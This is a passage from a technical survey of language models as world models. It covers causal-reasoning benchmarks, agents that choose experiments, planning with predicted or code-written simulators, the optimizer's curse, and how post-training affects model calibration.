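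Zečević and colleagues accept that models often answer causal questions correctly but attribute this to recall. They call the models "causal parrots", which repeat causal statements from their training text. Since that text also contains false statements, recall would explain why the models are only sometimes right.

Some of the evidence for recall comes from Kıcıman's own study. *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2024) reports that after seeing part of a table from the Tübingen collection, GPT-4 could reproduce 61% of the rest.

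Feng and colleagues tested OLMo, a seven-billion-parameter model with public training data, and found that the more often a causal relation appeared in that data, the more likely the model was to answer questions about it correctly. "Smoking causes lung cancer" appeared 13,652 times, and the reverse, "lung cancer causes smoking", appeared 99 times. The model's confidence in a correct relation tended to fall when the reverse was relatively common.

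The researchers then made up 100 causal relations between nonsense words such as "blaonge" and "goloneke", and inserted them into training documents up to 1,000 times each. Accuracy rose with the number of insertions. Because the researchers controlled how often each relation appeared, this result is stronger evidence than the correlation in the original data. But it comes from a small model and doesn't show that larger models can only recall causal relations.

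A recalled fact is useful to a planner as long as it holds where the planner is acting. Feng and colleagues give the example of rain causing flooding, which is plausible in a heavy downpour with poor drainage but not in light rain with good drainage. A planner also often needs the probability of an effect, and a recalled fact usually gives only the direction.

### Calculating with a given graph

CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, was an early attempt to test calculation separately from recall. A program picks a causal graph and some probabilities, then turns them into a short story followed by a yes-or-no question at one of the three levels of Pearl's causal hierarchy. Some versions use nonsense words, and others use causal links that contradict common sense.

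In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new questions with this program. GPT-3.5 answered 56% correctly and GPT-4 answered 71%. GPT-5.5, using step-by-step reasoning, answered 95%. It did about as well on the original nonsense questions (94%) and on those that contradict common sense (95%).

Clarke and colleagues doubt that these scores show causal reasoning. They trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on surface features such as a question's length and the first two probabilities in it, and it scored 87%. Comparing those two probabilities answers many questions about the effect of an action. This comparison is the correct method when nothing in the graph influences both the action and the outcome, but it also gave the right answer to some questions that listed seven probabilities.

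They also removed information that the calculation requires. Taking out the causal graph, the background conditions or both lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When the researchers removed some or all of the probabilities, which made the questions unanswerable, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time but got it wrong almost every time after they deleted "hard" from "hard-working".

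This is good evidence that a high CLadder score doesn't prove that a model can do the calculation, but weaker evidence that the models can't do it. In a story about familiar things, a model may guess a missing graph from the names, and a model that normally calculates may guess when it lacks the numbers.

The newer *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,200 counterfactual questions about chains of events with invented names such as "Ziklo". Most models scored about 50%, which is chance, but a prompt that guided GPT-4o through the causal steps raised its score from 53% to 76%. Clarke and colleagues later gave the same questions to newer models with a prompt that asked for a one-word answer, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 52% even with reasoning turned on.

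GPT-5.6 Sol is probably not worse at causal reasoning than GPT-4o. A model can score exactly 50% by giving the same answer to every question, as GPT-4o mini did in four of the five categories. The newer models may have interpreted the questions differently than the test's designers intended, or the requirement to answer in one word may have lowered their scores.

Both tests use yes-or-no answers. In the sprinkler example, a model could correctly answer that turning the sprinkler on makes a slippery path more likely without correctly estimating the increase, from 35% to 48%. High scores therefore don't show that a model can determine whether an action meets a planner's 90% threshold.

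### Inferring a graph from correlations

Corr2Cause, another early test, requires a model to decide whether a causal claim follows from the correlations among several variables. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes it as a collection of more than 200,000 examples. A claim counts as valid only if it holds in every causal graph that fits the correlations.

Suppose A and C are each correlated with B but not with each other. If the test's standard assumptions hold and nothing outside the three variables interferes, then A and C must both cause B. But if A and C are also correlated with each other, and become independent once B is known, we can't conclude that A causes B, because three causal graphs fit: A causes B and B causes C, C causes B and B causes A, or B causes both A and C.

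Most claims in the test are invalid, so researchers report F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both false alarms and missed valid claims. Random guessing scores 20. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) reports that GPT-4 scored 29. A fine-tuned version of GPT-3 scored 86 but fell to 47 when researchers renamed the variables, so it had probably learned patterns in the wording.

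Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar then tested two reasoning models from early 2025. Given a single prompt that set out the steps of a standard algorithm, o3-mini scored 66 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 65. When the researchers gave each step its own prompt and passed the results to the next, the scores rose to 84 and 80. Much of the earlier difficulty therefore seems to have come from having to carry out a long procedure correctly.

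### Choosing experiments

An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to collect its own evidence. In *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent studies records of imaginary crystals and then predicts another crystal's frequency from its other properties. With six variables and no experiments, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time, but its causal graph had an F1 score of only 0.47 out of 1. It could predict well without knowing what caused what, like the networks that forecast orbits without finding Newton's law. When it could also run experiments, its graph score rose to 0.80, but its accuracy in predicting the frequency fell to 80%. Many failures came from stopping too early. The agents typically left about half of their experiments unused, and failed runs ended with hypotheses that contradicted the agents' own data.

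In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to find the direct causes of an outcome. The variables had random names, and each observation or experiment used up part of a fixed budget. If A affects B and B affects the outcome, changing A alone will also change the outcome. To find out whether A also affects the outcome directly, the model must change A while holding B fixed.

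When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the results of such controlled experiments, it found the right causes in 14 of 15 cases. With the same amount of data from uncontrolled experiments, it found them in 9. The researchers attribute 94.5% of all the models' errors to the choice of experiments. This figure is high partly because they assign each error to the earliest step that went wrong, and a model that never tests a variable has no results to misread.

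GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without being told to and found the right causes in all 15 of its cases. Written instructions led three other models to run controlled experiments too, with success rates of 87%, 73% and 40%. A standard statistical procedure with the same budget succeeded in 299 of 300 trials.

A planner needs to know the direct effects of A when it considers several actions together, such as changing A while also setting B. If it plans to change only A and let everything else respond, the total effect is enough, and an experiment can measure that by changing A without holding other variables fixed.

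*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a planner's problem. An agent has 15 experiments to repair a failing system with about 25 controls, such as a greenhouse or a data centre. The researchers assigned the causal role of each control at random, so knowledge of real greenhouses is an unreliable guide. A repair counts if it achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement.

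GPT-6 Astra repaired 53% of the systems and both repaired and correctly explained 43%. Claude Opus 5.5 did both for 17%. The models did much better when a question specified the effect to measure. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 96% of such questions correctly but almost never repaired a system.

The two GPT-6 models tested a useful control on its own in more than 90% of systems but found a working repair in only about half. They often missed the right dose or a second control that the repair required. No model repaired more than 6% of the systems with two independent faults. A simple script ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them. It repaired 51% of all systems, nearly as many as GPT-6 Astra, though it also failed when there were two faults.

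Limited memory was part of the problem. The agents normally saw only their latest result and their own notes, though they could use code to look up earlier data. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the full history, the share of systems it both repaired and explained rose from 41% to 56%.

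## Planning trials with predicted outcomes and with written simulators

The best way to test whether a simulator helps an agent is to run the same agent with and without it. Early trials in 2023 and 2024 found clear gains, although some came from other parts of the system.

### Tree search with predicted states

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Reasoning via Planning, which uses a language model inside a tree search. One of the tests was Blocksworld, a puzzle in which an agent moves up to five coloured blocks, one at a time, until they form the required stacks. The state is a written description of where each block is. The language model, LLaMA-33B, rates the possible moves and predicts the result of each.

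The planner builds a tree in which each node is a predicted state and each branch is an action. It grows the tree by repeating four steps:

1. It follows branches down from the current state until it reaches the edge of the tree. At each node it takes the action with the highest value of Q + w√(ln N / n). Q is the estimated future reward, N is the number of earlier visits to the node, n is the number of times the search has tried the action, and w sets how much the search explores.
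2. It adds new actions to the tree, and the language model predicts the state that each would produce.
3. It continues from a new state, taking the move with the best quick score and predicting the result, until it reaches the goal or a depth limit.
4. It uses the rewards along this route to update Q for every action on it.

Suppose w is 1 and the search has visited a node ten times. It tried one action eight times, with an estimated value of 0.6, and another twice, with an estimated value of 0.4. The formula gives 1.14 for the first and 1.47 for the second, so the search next picks the second action, which it has tried less often.

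The reward in Blocksworld depends on the probability that the language model assigns to a move and on how many of the goal's conditions the predicted state meets, with a very large bonus for meeting them all. After 10 or 20 rounds, the planner outputs a single plan.

| Share of puzzles solved | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, one plan | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, at least one of ten plans correct | 23% | 7% | 0% |
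| LLaMA-33B with tree search, 20 rounds | 100% | 88% | 42% |
| GPT-4, one plan | 50% | 63% | 40% |

With search, a small model did better than a much stronger one without it. However, the search also used a list of legal moves from the puzzle's rules and a reward that measured how close each predicted state was to the goal, neither of which the plain models had. The language model still had to predict where the blocks would end up, so the results on short puzzles show that it could do this reliably for a few moves.

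Search added much less on school maths problems, where an action is a sub-question and the next state includes its answer. LLaMA-33B solved 29% of the problems with one attempt, 47% with a majority vote over ten attempts, and 49% with ten rounds of tree search. Most of the gain over a single attempt could therefore come from sampling more answers. The search also rewarded sub-questions that the model answered consistently over repeated samples, whether or not those answers were right.

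### Looking one click ahead

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces WebDreamer, a system that plans on websites by using a language model to simulate the results of clicks. This avoids exploring by clicking on the real site, where an agent may place an order it can't undo.

At each step, GPT-4o proposes several actions and drops those that look irrelevant. For each remaining action, it writes a short description of how the page would change. It then scores the predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and averages the scores over several simulations. In one example, the agent chooses between clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into a text box. "Electronics" gets the highest score, 0.8, so the agent clicks it, looks at the real page and repeats the process.

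The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. The rows with a simulator all use GPT-4o for scoring and differ only in the model that predicts the pages.

| | VisualWebArena (233 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks) | Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulator | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| GPT-4o as simulator | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B as simulator | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
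| Qwen2-VL-7B, trained on web interactions | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |

The benefit seems to depend on the quality of the predictions. An untrained small model was useless as a simulator on two of the three benchmarks, but it nearly matched GPT-4o after training on 3.1 million interactions. The samples are small, though, and the gain on Mind2Web-Live is five more tasks out of 104.

Gu and colleagues also had GPT-4o score the candidate actions directly, without predicting their results. This helped only slightly, so most of the gain did not come from reconsidering the options alone.

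Simulating two or three steps ahead still beat the agent without a simulator, but worked less well than simulating one step. Errors build up over longer rollouts, and GPT-4o tended to imagine convenient next actions that the predicted page did not offer. Every route then looked promising, so the scores no longer separated good first clicks from bad ones.

On VisualWebArena, a tree search that clicked through the actual sites completed 26.2% of tasks, slightly more than WebDreamer. But the search took about four times as long and had to reset the site whenever it backtracked, which isn't possible on a live shopping site. WebDreamer took two to three times as long as the agent without a simulator.

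These results are dated. The agents failed most of their tasks, which left a lot of room for improvement. In the WebShop trials described earlier, GPT-5 gained only about three points from simulating its checkout first.

### Agents with a perfect simulator

In both of these systems, a fixed procedure determines when to simulate and how to use the result. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) left those decisions to the agent. They gave nine vision-language models, which take images as well as text, a simulator that the models could use at any point.

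In the agent tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment. The models had to cross a frozen lake without falling in, find their way through rooms, move objects with a robot arm, and push boxes onto targets in the puzzle game Sokoban. The table shows the average success rates and how often each model used the simulator at least once.

| | Without simulator | With simulator | Cases in which it used the simulator |
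|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | nearly 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

Six of the nine models did worse when they had access to perfect predictions. Qian and colleagues summarise the falls as up to 5%, but Llama 4 Maverick's average fell by 8 percentage points. Since the simulator made no errors, the falls must be due to how the agents used it or how the trial was set up. When the researchers required the agents to simulate before acting, average performance fell on all four tasks.

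They also tested the models on questions about pictures, with a video generator as the simulator. Several models used it in fewer than 1% of cases, and GPT-5 never did. Access to the simulator made almost no difference to accuracy. The generated frames were sometimes flawed, so the models may have been right to ignore them.

Overall, the agents misused about 15% of the predicted rollouts. In the agent tasks, they often simulated and replanned repeatedly without making progress. With pictures, they tended to seek confirmation of a single guess. If the guess was wrong, a vague request could produce a plausible image that agreed with it. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several competing possibilities instead. They used GPT-4o to help label the causes of success and failure, so the exact shares are uncertain.

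Agents that simulated more often also failed more often, but this doesn't show that simulating caused the failures, because an agent may simulate more when a task is hard. In the paper's procedure, each simulation also counts towards the step limit, so some agents may have run out of steps. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may use a simulator better.

Training may help agents use foresight. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a two-billion-parameter model to write what it expected to happen and how likely its plan was to succeed. When they added this only in post-training, the model learned to write convincing forecasts that had little to do with what happened next. The method worked better when they first trained the model on many recorded tasks, with summaries of later events inserted before the actions.

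The model was then trained by reinforcement learning. Part of its reward was 1 point if its plan succeeded and 0 if it failed, minus the Brier score of its forecast. A forecast of 90% thus earned 0.99 if the plan succeeded and −0.81 if it failed, while a forecast of 50% earned 0.75 or −0.25. Like the padlock model in the section on theory, the model learned from the results of its own actions. The full training beat other training methods on web search and maths, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it on tasks with irreversible actions.

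### How search picks out the model's mistakes

A planner that compares many predictions tends to choose a plan that its world model has overestimated. Suppose ten plans are equally good, and the model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero. The planner chooses the plan with the highest estimate, which is the one with the most favourable error.

For n plans, the average size of that error, in standard deviations, is

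n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that an error is below x.

| Number of plans compared | Average overrating of the best-looking plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 standard deviations |
| 10 | 1.54 standard deviations |
| 100 | 2.51 standard deviations |
| 1,000 | 3.24 standard deviations |

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. It matters for decisions like the one in the first section, where success gains 1, failure loses 9 and the agent should act only if the chance of success is above 90%. Suppose each of ten plans has an 85% chance of success, and the model's estimates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A single estimate exceeds 90% about 16% of the time, but at least one of the ten does so 82% of the time, and the highest estimate averages 92.7%. The agent will therefore usually act when it should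 hold off, losing 0.5 on average each time.

The same model could look well calibrated on ordinary questions. Suppose it forecasts a broad mix of events whose true probabilities average 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and its errors are the same size as before. Events it gives a 70% chance will happen about 69% of the time, because a high forecast in this mix usually reflects an event that is likely, whereas a high forecast among ten equally good plans reflects only error.

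Choosing the plan with the highest forecast would do no harm if the forecasts were calibrated for the particular plans being compared. In this example, a model calibrated that way would give every plan 85%. But a planner's options are usually different ways of doing the same task, so they are likely to differ less than the questions in a calibration test. A good score on that test is therefore not enough to judge how far to trust the forecast for the chosen plan.

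Search can still be worthwhile when some plans really are better than others, because the highest estimate usually belongs to one of the better ones, even if it is too high. Errors that affect all the plans equally don't influence the choice. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average overrating of the plan chosen from ten falls from 1.54 to 1.09 standard deviations. An independent second estimate of the chosen plan would remove the bias. Asking the same language model again removes only the part of the error that varies between answers, so any mistake that comes from a false belief about the environment will remain.

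### Writing the simulator as a program

A code world model is a simulator that a language model writes as a program. *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) tested code world models on grid puzzles such as Sokoban. The agent first takes at least ten random actions and records the results. GPT-4 then reads a sample of these records and writes a program that predicts the next state and the reward.

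The agent runs the program on everything it has recorded. If a prediction is wrong, the agent shows GPT-4 the failed cases and asks it to fix the program. Once the program reproduces the whole record, an ordinary planning algorithm uses it to choose actions. If the real puzzle then behaves differently from the program's prediction, the agent adds the result to the record and asks for another fix.

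Repairs produce many versions of the program, and the agent has to decide which one to repair next. For each version, it keeps a probability distribution over the chance that a repair will succeed. This starts as a beta distribution with parameters 1 + 5h and 1 + 5(1 − h), where h is the share of records that the version explains. A version that explains 60% of the records starts with an average of 4/7, or 57%, and one that explains 50% starts at 50%. A failed repair adds 1 to the second parameter, which would lower the first version's average to 4/8, equal to the second's. The agent draws a random value from each distribution and repairs the version with the highest draw. It therefore favours promising versions but becomes more likely to try others as repairs fail.

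WorldCoder also requires the program to include a way to earn a reward. If the goal is to open a door with a key that the agent has never found, GPT-4 might write a program in which touching the key earns a reward. This is probably wrong, but it sends the agent to look for the key. Such optimism is useful for exploring a puzzle where mistakes do no harm, but it would be a bad way to manage a company's servers, because the agent is designed to prefer programs that predict success.

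Tang and colleagues report that WorldCoder learned from far less experience than deep reinforcement learning, which needed over a million steps to learn Sokoban with two boxes. After learning the rules, WorldCoder needed at most one call to GPT-4 for each new task, whereas most language agents call a model at every step. But Tang and colleagues assume that the agent can see the whole state and that each action has only one possible result.

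### Dice and hidden cards

*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to games with chance and hidden information. Gemini 2.5 Pro received the written rules of a game and records of five games played at random, then wrote a program that listed the legal moves, updated the state, worked out what each player could see and gave the final score. The program represented chance as an extra player who rolls the dice or deals the cards with fixed probabilities.

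Each recorded move served as a test of the program. When a test failed, the language model received the error message and revised the code, up to a limit of 500 calls. A tree search then used the finished program to run 1,000 simulations before each move.

In a card game, the planner also needs a belief state. Lehrach and colleagues had the language model write a second program for this, an inference function. It takes what a player has seen and done so far and returns a complete history that could have produced it, including the hidden cards. To test the function, they replayed that history through the game program and checked that the player would have seen the same things.

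This test checks whether a hidden state is possible, but not how probable it is. Suppose a game uses only a jack, a queen and a king, and you hold the queen. Your opponent always bets with the king and bets with the jack one time in three. After a bet, the chance that they hold the king is 75%. An inference function that returns the king and the jack equally often would still pass every test, because both are possible. Lehrach and colleagues acknowledge this limit but argue that knowing which states are possible already helps a lot in games.

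In the "open deck" condition, the system trained on records that showed everyone's cards after the fact. In the "closed deck" condition, the records showed only what one player saw, so the system could test only whether the two programs together reproduced those observations.

The programs were accurate for every game except gin rummy, one of the ten, which has a complicated scoring procedure. The program for Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker, took an average of 4.4 calls to the language model. After 500 calls, the gin rummy program still got more than a fifth of new transitions wrong, and its inference function was right only about half the time with an open deck and 10% of the time with a closed one.

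In the five games without hidden information, the planner beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves and played about as well as a planner that had the real game code. When trained with an open deck, it beat or tied Gemini in four of the five games with hidden information. The win at gin rummy means little, because Gemini often failed to produce a valid move. Still, Gemini was much more useful for writing a simulator than for playing the games directly.

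### A rule that the tests missed

A program can pass all its tests and still be wrong about positions that matter for planning. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) first confirmed that planning with a written program generally works better than having the language model choose moves itself. In Connect Four, tree search with programs written by GPT-5-series models beat the same language model by 29 games to 1. All the experiments together cost about $2 in model calls. In small games with complete rules, every program that passed its tests was also right about the positions the search visited.

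He then made a board game with a tiebreak rule that decides only 2.5% of random games but about half of those between competent players. A program without this rule could get a perfect score on a test of random games, and it was right about more than 98% of the positions that a planner looked at. But a planner using this program scored 40.4% over 4,800 games against a planner with the true rules, counting draws as half. A planner with the true rules scored 49.5% against another with the same rules, so leaving out the tiebreak rule lowered the score by about nine points.

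If a rule comes up in a fraction r of random games, a test of N such games misses it with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. At r = 2.5%, a test of five games misses the rule 88% of the time, and a test of a hundred misses it 8% of the time. Multiplying this probability by the damage done by not knowing the rule gives the expected damage. The danger is greatest for rules that random play almost never triggers but good play often does.

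The language models accurately translated the rules they were given into code, so completing the written rules was the better way to repair the program. Larger tests would not have been enough, because the models did not infer the missing rule and add it to the code even when the examples showed it being applied.

The same problem affects inference functions. In a small game that Aguilar Martín designed for the purpose, a faulty function passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, but the planner that used it lost every game. He then replaced one of the random games with one played by a competent planner. The function made four errors and failed the new test. A simulator's test cases should therefore include situations that a planner would seek out, not only those that come up at random.

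### Programs that state probabilities

Most of the programs described so far return a single next state. A probabilistic program includes random choices, so it can represent uncertainty about the current state and the effect of an action. *From Word Models to World Models* (2023), by Wong and colleagues, proposes using language models to translate ordinary language into such programs. Each program contains the evidence, a question and a model of how situations arise, and a separate inference procedure calculates the answer.

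For the server in the first section, the program could be as short as this:

healthy = true with probability 0.5
restart: if not healthy, healthy = true with probability 0.4
answers = true with probability 0.9 if healthy, otherwise 0.3
evidence: answers is true
question: how probable is healthy?

The inference procedure returns 87.5%, which is correct given these numbers. Anyone can see and change the assumptions that led to this figure, which isn't possible when a language model simply writes "about 90%".

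But the accuracy of the answer depends on the numbers in the program. If a restart repairs a faulty server only 10% of the time, the correct answer is 79%, but the program will still return 87.5%. Writing uncertainty down as code prevents mistakes in the calculation, but someone has to use data to estimate how often restarts work or accept the language model's guess.

Later systems fit more of the program to experience. Lehrach and colleagues describe POMDP Coder (Aidan Curtis and colleagues, 2025), in which a language model helps build a probabilistic program for a partly hidden environment. POMDP Coder assumes that the agent learns the hidden states afterwards, which makes the fitting much easier.

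*PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single large program with many small ones, each covering part of how the world behaves. The system multiplies their probabilities together and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, if one program gives an 80% chance that a ball moves left and another gives 60%, the products are 0.48 for moving left and 0.08 for not moving left, so the combined probability of moving left is 86%. Using small programs makes it easier to add a rule without rewriting the rest. But if two programs rely on the same evidence, multiplying their probabilities counts it twice and makes the forecast overconfident, unless the system weights them suitably.

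### Cost, checking and coverage

| | Language model predicts each step | Language model writes a program |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of setting up | Low with prompting, high with training | A few calls to several hundred for a game |
| Cost of a simulated step | At least one model call | Running ordinary code |
| How to check it | Compare samples with real outcomes | Read it, test it and repeat any run exactly |
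| What it can cover | Almost anything that text can describe | Environments whose rules someone can write down |
| Typical failure | A plausible but false detail | A missing or misunderstood rule |

When a planner searches widely, running a written simulator takes much less computation than querying a language model. A thousand simulations before each move would take at least a thousand calls if a language model made the predictions. However, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out that repeatedly writing and repairing programs can also take a lot of computation. A program is worth writing when the agent will use the same rules many times.

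Direct prediction can be used in more environments than written simulators can. A program can predict exactly what happens when an agent deletes a row from a database, but nobody can write a short one that predicts what a customer will reply or what an unfamiliar website will show. Li and colleagues conclude in their survey that code gives more reproducible results where an environment has precise rules, while free text is more flexible but does little to keep a simulation consistent.

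### Combining the two

Several systems from 2026 use the method best suited to each part of a prediction. The workspace simulator by Li, Inan and colleagues, which reads from the real system before predicting a change to it, also uses Python for exact operations. If an action would replace a word throughout a document, the simulator fetches the document and runs the replacement in code. The language model only selects the operation, so it can't introduce errors by copying out the text.

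Reading one item at a time also makes searching for information more efficient. A customer's record may name an account, the account may name a policy, and the policy may contain the exception that decides the outcome. If there are ten possibilities at each of the three steps, a simulator that uses each read to choose the next needs at most four reads. A simulator that must choose all its reads in advance may need close to a thousand to be almost sure of including the right item.

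Li, Inan and colleagues tested the simulator on customer service, everyday apps and office work. An agent planned up to 16 complete attempts in simulation, picked one and carried it out in the real environment. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro on retail customer service, the chosen plan succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 19% when the model predicted each result in a single step from a fixed description. Across all tasks and models, the average advantage was 40 percentage points. The new simulator also outperformed a Qwen-AgentWorld model by 12 points on average.

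Going from one simulated attempt to 16 raised the average success rate from 48% to 67%, so choosing among simulated plans helped overall, even though it tends to favor overrated ones. The results give only the real success rates, so they don't show how overrated the chosen plans were. Li, Inan and colleagues also compared the simulator with an upper limit, in which the agent tried its candidate plans in the real environment. Combining two or four predictions of each result, instead of using one, raised success rates and brought them closer to that limit.

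Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, combine a language agent with a small network that learns the environment's transitions. The network proposes a route, and the language model fills in the actions while the system keeps its imagined states consistent with the network's predictions. The combination raised success rates on four planning benchmarks and reduced the spread of false states from one step to the next. All four benchmarks have a graph structure with transitions that a small network can learn, so the gains may not extend to open websites.

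In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent uses a program to store and update the state of a visual world, and a video model turns that state into images. The program determines what has happened, so the video model only has to make it look realistic.

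## Measurements of calibration

A planner that simulates outcomes also has to decide how far to trust each prediction. If an action is worth taking only when its chance of success is above 90%, the planner needs a probability, which it can get from a language model in several ways.

### Reading a model's confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to read the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer. In a variant called P(True), researchers show the model an answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the word "true". They can also ask for verbalised confidence, which the model gives as a percentage or a phrase such as "very high". Another way is to ask the same question many times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and see how large each group is. Finally, researchers can train a probe to predict from the model's activations whether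 its answer is correct.

These methods can disagree about a single question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. Giving a date under that instruction implied confidence, but the variation across attempts implied uncertainty.

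Suppose a researcher applied all the methods to a question like this one. The figures in the table are invented.

| Method | Finding | Confidence in 3 July |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The model gives the exact wording "3 July" a probability of 20% | 20% |
| Repeated answers | Four answers out of ten mean 3 July, in various wordings | 40% |
| Verbalised confidence | The model writes that it is 90% sure | 90% |
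| Probe | The activations resemble those behind earlier wrong answers | 15% |

The token probability is lower than the share of repeated answers that agree because the model divides its probability among "3 July", "July 3rd" and other wordings. Repeated answers show how stable an answer is, so a model that always makes the same mistake will look certain. Verbalised confidence is ordinary generated text and need not match either figure. A probe must be trained on examples of right and wrong answers, and may fail on questions unlike those examples.

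### From base model to assistant

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could judge their own answers to some extent, according to the summary in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026).

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared the model's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. The base model was well calibrated, and the post-trained model was noticeably less so.

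Newer open models show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six models before and after post-training on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. It measured each model's confidence in all four options, not only the one the model chose. The table shows the expected calibration error for the largest model in each family, before and after post-training.

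| | Answer token | P(True) | Percentage | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.06 → 0.11 | 0.03 → 0.11 | 0.17 → 0.41 | 0.27 → 0.45 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.04 → 0.14 | 0.13 → 0.19 | 0.40 → 0.68 | 0.36 → 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.10 → 0.25 | 0.04 → 0.32 | 0.52 → 0.68 | 0.34 → 0.46 |

The calibration error of the answer token rose by an average of 15.8 percentage points across all six models. Post-training accounted for 13.1 of those points, and the chat format for the rest. Accuracy improved by about five points, but the Brier score got worse for every model.

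The percentages were especially poorly calibrated. Only one option in four is correct, so an error of 0.68 implies an average stated confidence of about 93%, assuming all the errors are overconfident. The four options are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities should add up to 100%, but Qwen3's added up to about 370%.

This seems to conflict with a 2023 study by Katherine Tian and colleagues, who found that verbalised confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in post-trained models. The methods may explain part of the difference, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues made each model rate answers it would not have chosen. A planner often needs such ratings to compare actions the model would not have proposed first.

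The models also rated an answer higher when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's. The difference averaged 16 points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with words. Presenting answers as the user's therefore improved calibration without retraining. But three quarters of the answers in this test were wrong, so anything that lowered all the ratings would have helped. For planning, confidence needs to fall more for bad predictions than for good ones.

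In other tests, too, post-training tends to make models overconfident. *SupportCal* (2026) finds that base models are generally better calibrated than their post-trained versions on medical questions, and *BaseCal* (2026) shows that post-trained models from three families are overconfident on trivia questions.

The loss of calibration may be partly in how the model expresses its confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a direction in a base model's activations tracks its confidence. Adding that direction to the post-trained model's activations changed its stated confidence in all three model families tested. *BaseCal* also recovers better-calibrated confidence from activations. Like the experiments on belief states in the section on small models, these results suggest that a model's activations can contain better information about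 its uncertainty than its output.

### Why rewarding correct answers distorts confidence

Suppose the information available to a model implies a 60% chance that answer A is right and a 40% chance that answer B is. When the model is trained to predict text, it gets the lowest average log-loss by assigning the answers those probabilities. Now suppose reinforcement learning gives it a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Answering A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time earns an average reward of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, while always answering A earns 0.6. The training therefore pushes the model's probability of A towards 100%, even though A is still right only 60% of the time.

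Reasoning before answering makes the token probability harder to interpret. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) sampled 64 responses to each question from Qwen3 models that reason and then output their decision as a single token. In between 95% and 99.9% of the responses, the model gave that token a probability above 99%, whether or not the answer was right. These were the ordinary Qwen3 models, apparently after post-training, so their overconfidence doesn't contradict the results for base models.

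The researchers then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer. The model switched to the new answer in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 100%. The final token mostly repeats the reasoning's conclusion, so its probability gives little information about whether that conclusion is correct. Reinforcement learning could not favour well-calibrated responses because the models produced almost none.

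Confidence earlier in the reasoning may be more useful. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compares confidence before, during and after reasoning on maths problems. In models trained with reinforcement learning, confidence became informative once the model had committed to an approach. Weighting answers by this confidence improved accuracy by 6.1 points over a simple majority vote. In models trained by on-policy distillation, where a model learns from a stronger model's feedback on its own outputs, confidence was most useful early on, and later it could be higher for worse answers. A planner therefore can't assume that a confidence measure suited to one model will suit another.

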